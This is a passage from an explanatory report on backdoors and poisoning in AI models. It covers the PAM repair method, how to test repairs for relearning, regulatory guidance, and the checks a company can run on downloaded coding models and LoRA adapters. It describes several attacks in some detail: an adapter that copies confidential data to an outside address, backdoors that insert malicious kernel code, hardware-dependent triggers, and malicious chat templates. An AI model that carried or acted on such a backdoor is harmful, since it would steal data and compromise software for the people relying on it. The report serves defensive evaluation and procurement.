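At $t=1$ the mixture is the repaired model, and lowering $t$ moves it back towards the poisoned one. With the usual repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the poisoned weights made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. With the repair based on the real trigger, attack success stayed low until the poisoned weights made up more than 80%. The usual repairs had stopped as soon as the trigger failed, while the model was still close to its poisoned state.

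Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the model further away. It begins by reconstructing the trigger with an existing method, then trains on clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. Each training step works as follows:

1. Make a temporary copy of the current model and move its weights a distance $\rho$ towards the poisoned model, which partly restores the backdoor.
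2. Work out which weight changes would make this copy answer correctly.
3. Apply those changes to the current model.

In this procedure, $\rho$ is a step size, unrelated to the coefficient above. PAM resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the model's weights in a known direction instead of searching for the worst change to an input.

In the CIFAR-10 test above, PAM left attack success between 1.1% and 4.9%, and retraining raised it only to between 2.7% and 8.3%. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, PAM lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 68.2%. After retraining, the trigger that differs for each image worked 14.3% of the time on the model repaired with PAM, compared with 1.9% on the model repaired using the real trigger.

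PAM's success depends on the quality of its reconstructed trigger and on $\rho$. Min and colleagues used a larger $\rho$ for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks than for the other two, but a defender who doesn't know the attack could not adjust $\rho$ to suit it. They suggest increasing $\rho$ only as long as accuracy stays above a chosen level, such as 92%. All four attacks are older than PAM, so none was an attempt to evade it, and the tests did not include language models.

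### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test would keep the trigger secret from whoever runs the repair, as TrojAI did, and fix all settings before anyone measures attack success. It would include clean-label poison and kinds of trigger that the designers had not used during development. It would also include simple attacks, because success against difficult ones does not guarantee success against them. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, a defence that filters training data by clustering left a plain patch trigger working 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100.

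Somebody who knows how the repair works should also try to plant a backdoor that survives it. For PAM, for example, the obvious target is the reconstruction step. The attacker needs as much time and computing power as the defender had, because the failure of a weak attack would prove little.

After the repair, the testers would retrain the model in two ways. Training on ordinary clean data imitates what customers do, and some language-model backdoors have come back during such training. Training on a few poisoned examples tests for relearning, and the testers would give a clean model the same examples for comparison. To choose the amount of poison, they can raise it until the clean model starts to learn the backdoor and then stay below that level. They would judge the repair by the gap between the two models. For the blended trigger, for instance, they would compare ANP's 54.9% with the clean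 model's 8.1%, not with zero.

Tests of a repair method should include clean models as well as poisoned ones. If poisoned models are rare, most of the models that cautious companies repair will be clean, and damage to those models is the main drawback of the defence. Abad and colleagues found that most of the papers they read did not discuss this damage. They recommend reporting it, along with running time and the spread of results over repeated runs.

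Each important use of a repaired model needs its own test, because an average score on a benchmark such as MMLU would not show that the repair had made a chatbot worse at programming or less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Testers should also measure how often the model gives the right answer when the trigger is present, as Wei and colleagues did for SAU.

All of this evaluates a repair method, but a company still has to decide whether the method worked on its own model. Scanning the repaired model again provides only weak evidence, because some TrojAI detectors that were perfect on strong backdoors did much worse on weaker ones. The company can get some more evidence from a rehearsal, in which it plants a backdoor in a copy of the model, repairs the copy with the same settings, and then runs the relearning test with the trigger it chose. If the planted backdoor returns easily, the repair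 is not good enough. If it does not, the company has some evidence that the repair works on similar backdoors, but the attacker may have used a different kind.

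## What should be tested before a third-party model is put to use?

Governments and standards bodies publish advice for organisations that adopt other people's models. The broadest is NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a 2025 Australian guide released jointly with agencies in seven other countries, including New Zealand. NIST (2025) gives more technical detail in AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them that NIST describes as voluntary guidance. *Development-time threats*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, is written for working engineers. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act makes dealing with poisoning a legal duty.

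The four documents differ on adversarial testing and adversarial training. In the table, "evasion" means fooling a model with altered inputs.

| Document | Adversarial testing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC New Zealand and partners | Suggests tools that simulate attacks, to test for evasion and data extraction | Recommends it against poisoned data and unusual inputs |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Lists trigger inversion against backdoors, under the name "trigger reconstruction" | Lists it against evasion, but not among the defences against poisoning |
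| OWASP | Recommends it before release, against malicious training of agents | Recommends it mainly against evasion, and as possible help against triggers that alter data slightly |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Not named | Not named |

NCSC New Zealand and its partners are the most optimistic about adversarial training, stating that it strengthens a model's resistance to poisoned data and can improve its overall performance. However, Weng and colleagues found in their experiments that adversarial training strengthened a backdoor triggered by a sticker. Gao and colleagues blocked most backdoors only when they used perturbations suited to the triggers, and this reduced accuracy considerably.

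OWASP's narrower advice fits the evidence better, since Manoj and Blum's faint X was the kind of slight alteration it describes. However, OWASP classes adversarial training as a measure for whoever trains the model. For a model that is already trained, it recommends fine-tuning, pruning and adversarially robust distillation, in which a second model learns to copy the first while resisting altered inputs. NIST also lists pruning and fine-tuning as ways to clean a model known to contain a backdoor. It cautions that researchers designed most backdoor defences for convolutional image classifiers and fixed triggers.

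The joint guide also recommends testing a model before use and periodically afterwards, because unexpected results may indicate poisoning. OWASP warns that such tests typically miss backdoors. NIST calls designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a "critical open problem" and suggests treating every model as an untrusted part of the system.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For high-risk AI systems, Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires "where appropriate" measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks including data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act describes model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. That definition clearly covers a poisoned base model that a company fine-tunes. It less clearly covers an adapter that the company loads without further training,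 although the article also covers "model flaws". According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems covered by the Act's Annex III, which includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment postponing the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August.

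Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists only one such standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard specifying which backdoor tests would satisfy Article 15(5). In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also found shortcomings in the provisions themselves, in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

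Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing only from providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would not normally cover an ordinary coding assistant, so a company that adopts one has to decide for itself what to test.

### Checking the files and the base model

Suppose a company wants to use an open-weight coding model with 8 billion parameters, plus a downloaded adapter that tunes the model to the company's programming framework. The adapter can be dangerous even if the base model is clean. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a drug-research assistant whose 35 MB adapter contains a hidden instruction to copy confidential pharmacological data to an outside address before answering. Making that adapter took one graphics card and 270 training examples.

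The company first records where every file came from. It then checks each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and its digital signature, which shows who published it. This takes minutes and needs no graphics card. The checks catch tampering between the publisher and the company, but an adapter that was poisoned before the publisher signed it still passes.

Testing must cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the settings and the chat template, which formats each prompt. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. The count covers malicious files and templates, not backdoors in weights. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-access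 program at the end of the model files, then later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. A company that approved the first version and accepted updates automatically would have received the changed template without testing it. NCSC New Zealand and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved versions, which prevents this.

The next step is to compare the model with the developer's original release of the base model, if the company has it. The hashes should match, but they will not if somebody has compressed or converted the weights, so it is safer to download the original and convert it in-house. Comparing the weights themselves would expose a small edit like those in Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, because almost everything else would be identical. It would not expose a backdoor in the developer's own release, since both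 copies would contain it.

Adapters are harder to check because every adapter changes the base model. For each table of weights $W$ that it adjusts, a LoRA adapter stores two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, and the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and $r = 16$, the adapter stores about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. That makes it quick to examine, but the company still has to tell a suspicious change from a normal one.

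*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes screening adapters from their weights alone. This suits repositories that need to check many adapters before running any of them, without knowing the triggers. The two-stage check from CrowdStrike has a similar purpose. In TrojAI, though, weight analysis worked best when testers had many labelled models resembling the suspect, and a company with a single adapter would have to obtain those models first.

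The company can also run the model with and without the adapter on the same few thousand tasks, which takes one graphics card and perhaps a day. An adapter for a programming framework should not change how the model handles passwords or network addresses, so any difference there needs an explanation. Like other tests on ordinary inputs, this one can miss a backdoor.

### Scanning and red teaming

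The trigger scan should examine the model with the adapter loaded. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files but does no training, so it requires only modest computation. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some with LoRA fine-tuning, and this coding model falls within that range. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor, such as triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

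A clean scan should reassure the company more about some kinds of backdoor than others, because the scanner catches some more often. Suppose one adapter in 100 is poisoned and the scanner never flags a clean one. If it catches five out of six poisoned adapters, as in Microsoft's small test with insecure code, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.17%. If it catches one in five, the chance falls only to 0.8%.

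Red teaming should concentrate on words that will appear in the company's own work, because an attacker targeting a particular company will probably choose a trigger that the company uses. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that insert malicious code when asked to change the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every kernel change the models wrote contained the malicious code. One person made the models, training each on a single graphics card in between 14 minutes and a few hours.

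The company's list might include its products, repositories, customers, software packages and file paths, the tools the assistant can call, and present and future years. Testers give the model the same programming tasks with and without each word, then compare how often an analysis program finds security flaws, since even a clean model makes some mistakes. With 200 words and 100 attempts for each, the model has to write 20,000 programs. If the payload is easy to recognise, 100 clean attempts with a word rule out a backdoor that the word triggers more than about 3% of the time, by the formula given earlier for clean test runs. Testing combinations soon becomes impractical, since pairing each of the 200 words with 30 dates would take 600,000 programs.

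Testers don't always need the exact trigger to find a backdoor, but they do need text of the same kind. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a backdoor planted in an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reference to one RFC (a numbered internet standards document) as the trigger. The backdoor responded to a reference to any RFC, but not to references in the same format to ISO or NIST documents. A single RFC reference in the test set would therefore be enough to reveal it, and adding more ISO references would not help. The study also tried a detector based on a set of test prompts, which separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when the prompts included text close to the trigger. Without such text, it still caught most poisoned adapters and raised no false alarms. However, the model's task was to classify suspicious prompts, which is much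 simpler than writing software.

The tests should run in an isolated environment with fake passwords and fake confidential files, and testers should log every command and network connection. OWASP recommends this kind of monitoring for models from less trusted sources. The monitoring would expose an adapter like the one in Red Hat's example if the fake files resembled the data that activates it.

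A model should be tested on the same type of hardware the company will run it on. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor that stays dormant on an Nvidia graphics chip but runs a system command when the same weights are loaded on an Apple computer. It exploits tiny differences in how the two chips do arithmetic. A company that tests on rented Nvidia servers and then installs the model on its programmers' laptops could miss such a backdoor.

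### Retraining, repeat tests and limits

Retraining is optional, and it should come after the scan and the red teaming because it can hide a backdoor without removing it. For a model of this size, methods such as CROW take only minutes on one graphics card, but the company cannot measure whether the repair worked. The company would also have to check that the retrained model still writes good code.

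A simpler remedy for a suspicious adapter is to discard it and train a new one on the company's own examples. Red Hat's figures show that training a small adapter can take little computation. This removes anything hidden in the old adapter, but not a backdoor in the base model. Downloading the training examples from a stranger would be unwise, because Minnich and colleagues showed that poisoned datasets can also compromise coding agents.

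The company should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the weights, the adapter, the chat template, the hardware or the assistant's tools. Most of the work is computation, because the testers can reuse their prompts. The company also needs to protect the stored results, since NCSC New Zealand and its partners point out that a comparison is invalid if somebody has tampered with the reference data. Repeat tests can reveal changes since the last approval, but they miss any trigger that the original prompts did not cover.

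Limits on what the model may do can protect the company even if every test misses the backdoor. They require no access to the weights and very little computation. The company can run the assistant without passwords for live systems, let it connect only to listed addresses, and require a person's approval before it installs software or changes shared code. Red Hat, which sells software for enforcing such rules, argues for strict limits on network access and on what the model can do while running. OWASP also emphasises limiting the effects of unwanted behaviour.

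A list of permitted addresses would stop the data theft in Red Hat's example. It would also stop the command that Hu and colleagues' agents used to download and run an attacker's script, unless the script was on a permitted site such as a public code host. It would not stop the assistant from writing a program that works but has a subtle security flaw, because writing programs is its job. To catch such flaws, the company has to rely on code review and automated analysis, as it does for code its staff write.

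### When the model is available only through an API

Many companies rent a model through an API, an online interface that accepts prompts and returns replies. They do not have the model's weights, so they cannot compare, scan or retrain them.

| Step | With the model files | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Check hashes and signatures | Rely on the contract and the provider's records |
| Comparison | Compare weights and replies | Compare replies only |
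| Trigger scan | Possible | Impossible |
| Red teaming | On the company's own hardware | On the provider's hardware, usually for a fee per request |
| Retraining | Optional | Impossible |
| Repeat tests | After each change the company makes | On a schedule, since the provider may change the model |
| Limits on the model | Possible | Possible |

Red teaming and limits therefore matter more, but red teaming is less likely to succeed. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, only the team limited to sending prompts failed to find the hidden objective. Testing with confidential project names also reveals those names to the provider. The company cannot choose the chips, so it might test the model on one type of hardware and later receive replies from another.

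OWASP warns that providers may update a model silently. The company can ask for a fixed version and send the same few hundred prompts every day to look for changes. Most changes will be harmless, and a new backdoor might not affect the replies to these prompts at all. If the provider is hosting an open-weight model, it is better to download the developer's original, run it on the same prompts and investigate any large differences.

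A contract can make up for some of the access a buyer lacks. NCSC New Zealand and its partners recommend terms that grant audit rights and define who is responsible for security, and they want suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents. Audit rights are most useful if they let an independent specialist scan the model's weights on the provider's premises, because a review of paperwork would not find a trigger.

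### What developers check themselves

A company that rents a model depends almost entirely on the provider's checks, and a company that downloads one depends on the developer to have kept backdoors out of the original release. Microsoft, which develops and hosts models, recommends several layers of protection: securing the systems that build and deliver a model, evaluating and red-teaming it, monitoring it in use, and using governance to catch problems early. It also offers malware scanning for "high-visibility" models in Foundry, its platform for AI models.

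A malware scan would not detect a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft describes its trigger scanner separately, as research, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. Buyers should therefore ask what a provider means by "scanned".

The same caution applies to system cards, the reports developers publish about their models' abilities and safety tests. A model's refusal of dangerous requests is little evidence that it has no planted triggers. It would be more useful to know whether the people searching for backdoors had the weights and training data, and how many deliberately planted backdoors they found in a blind trial.
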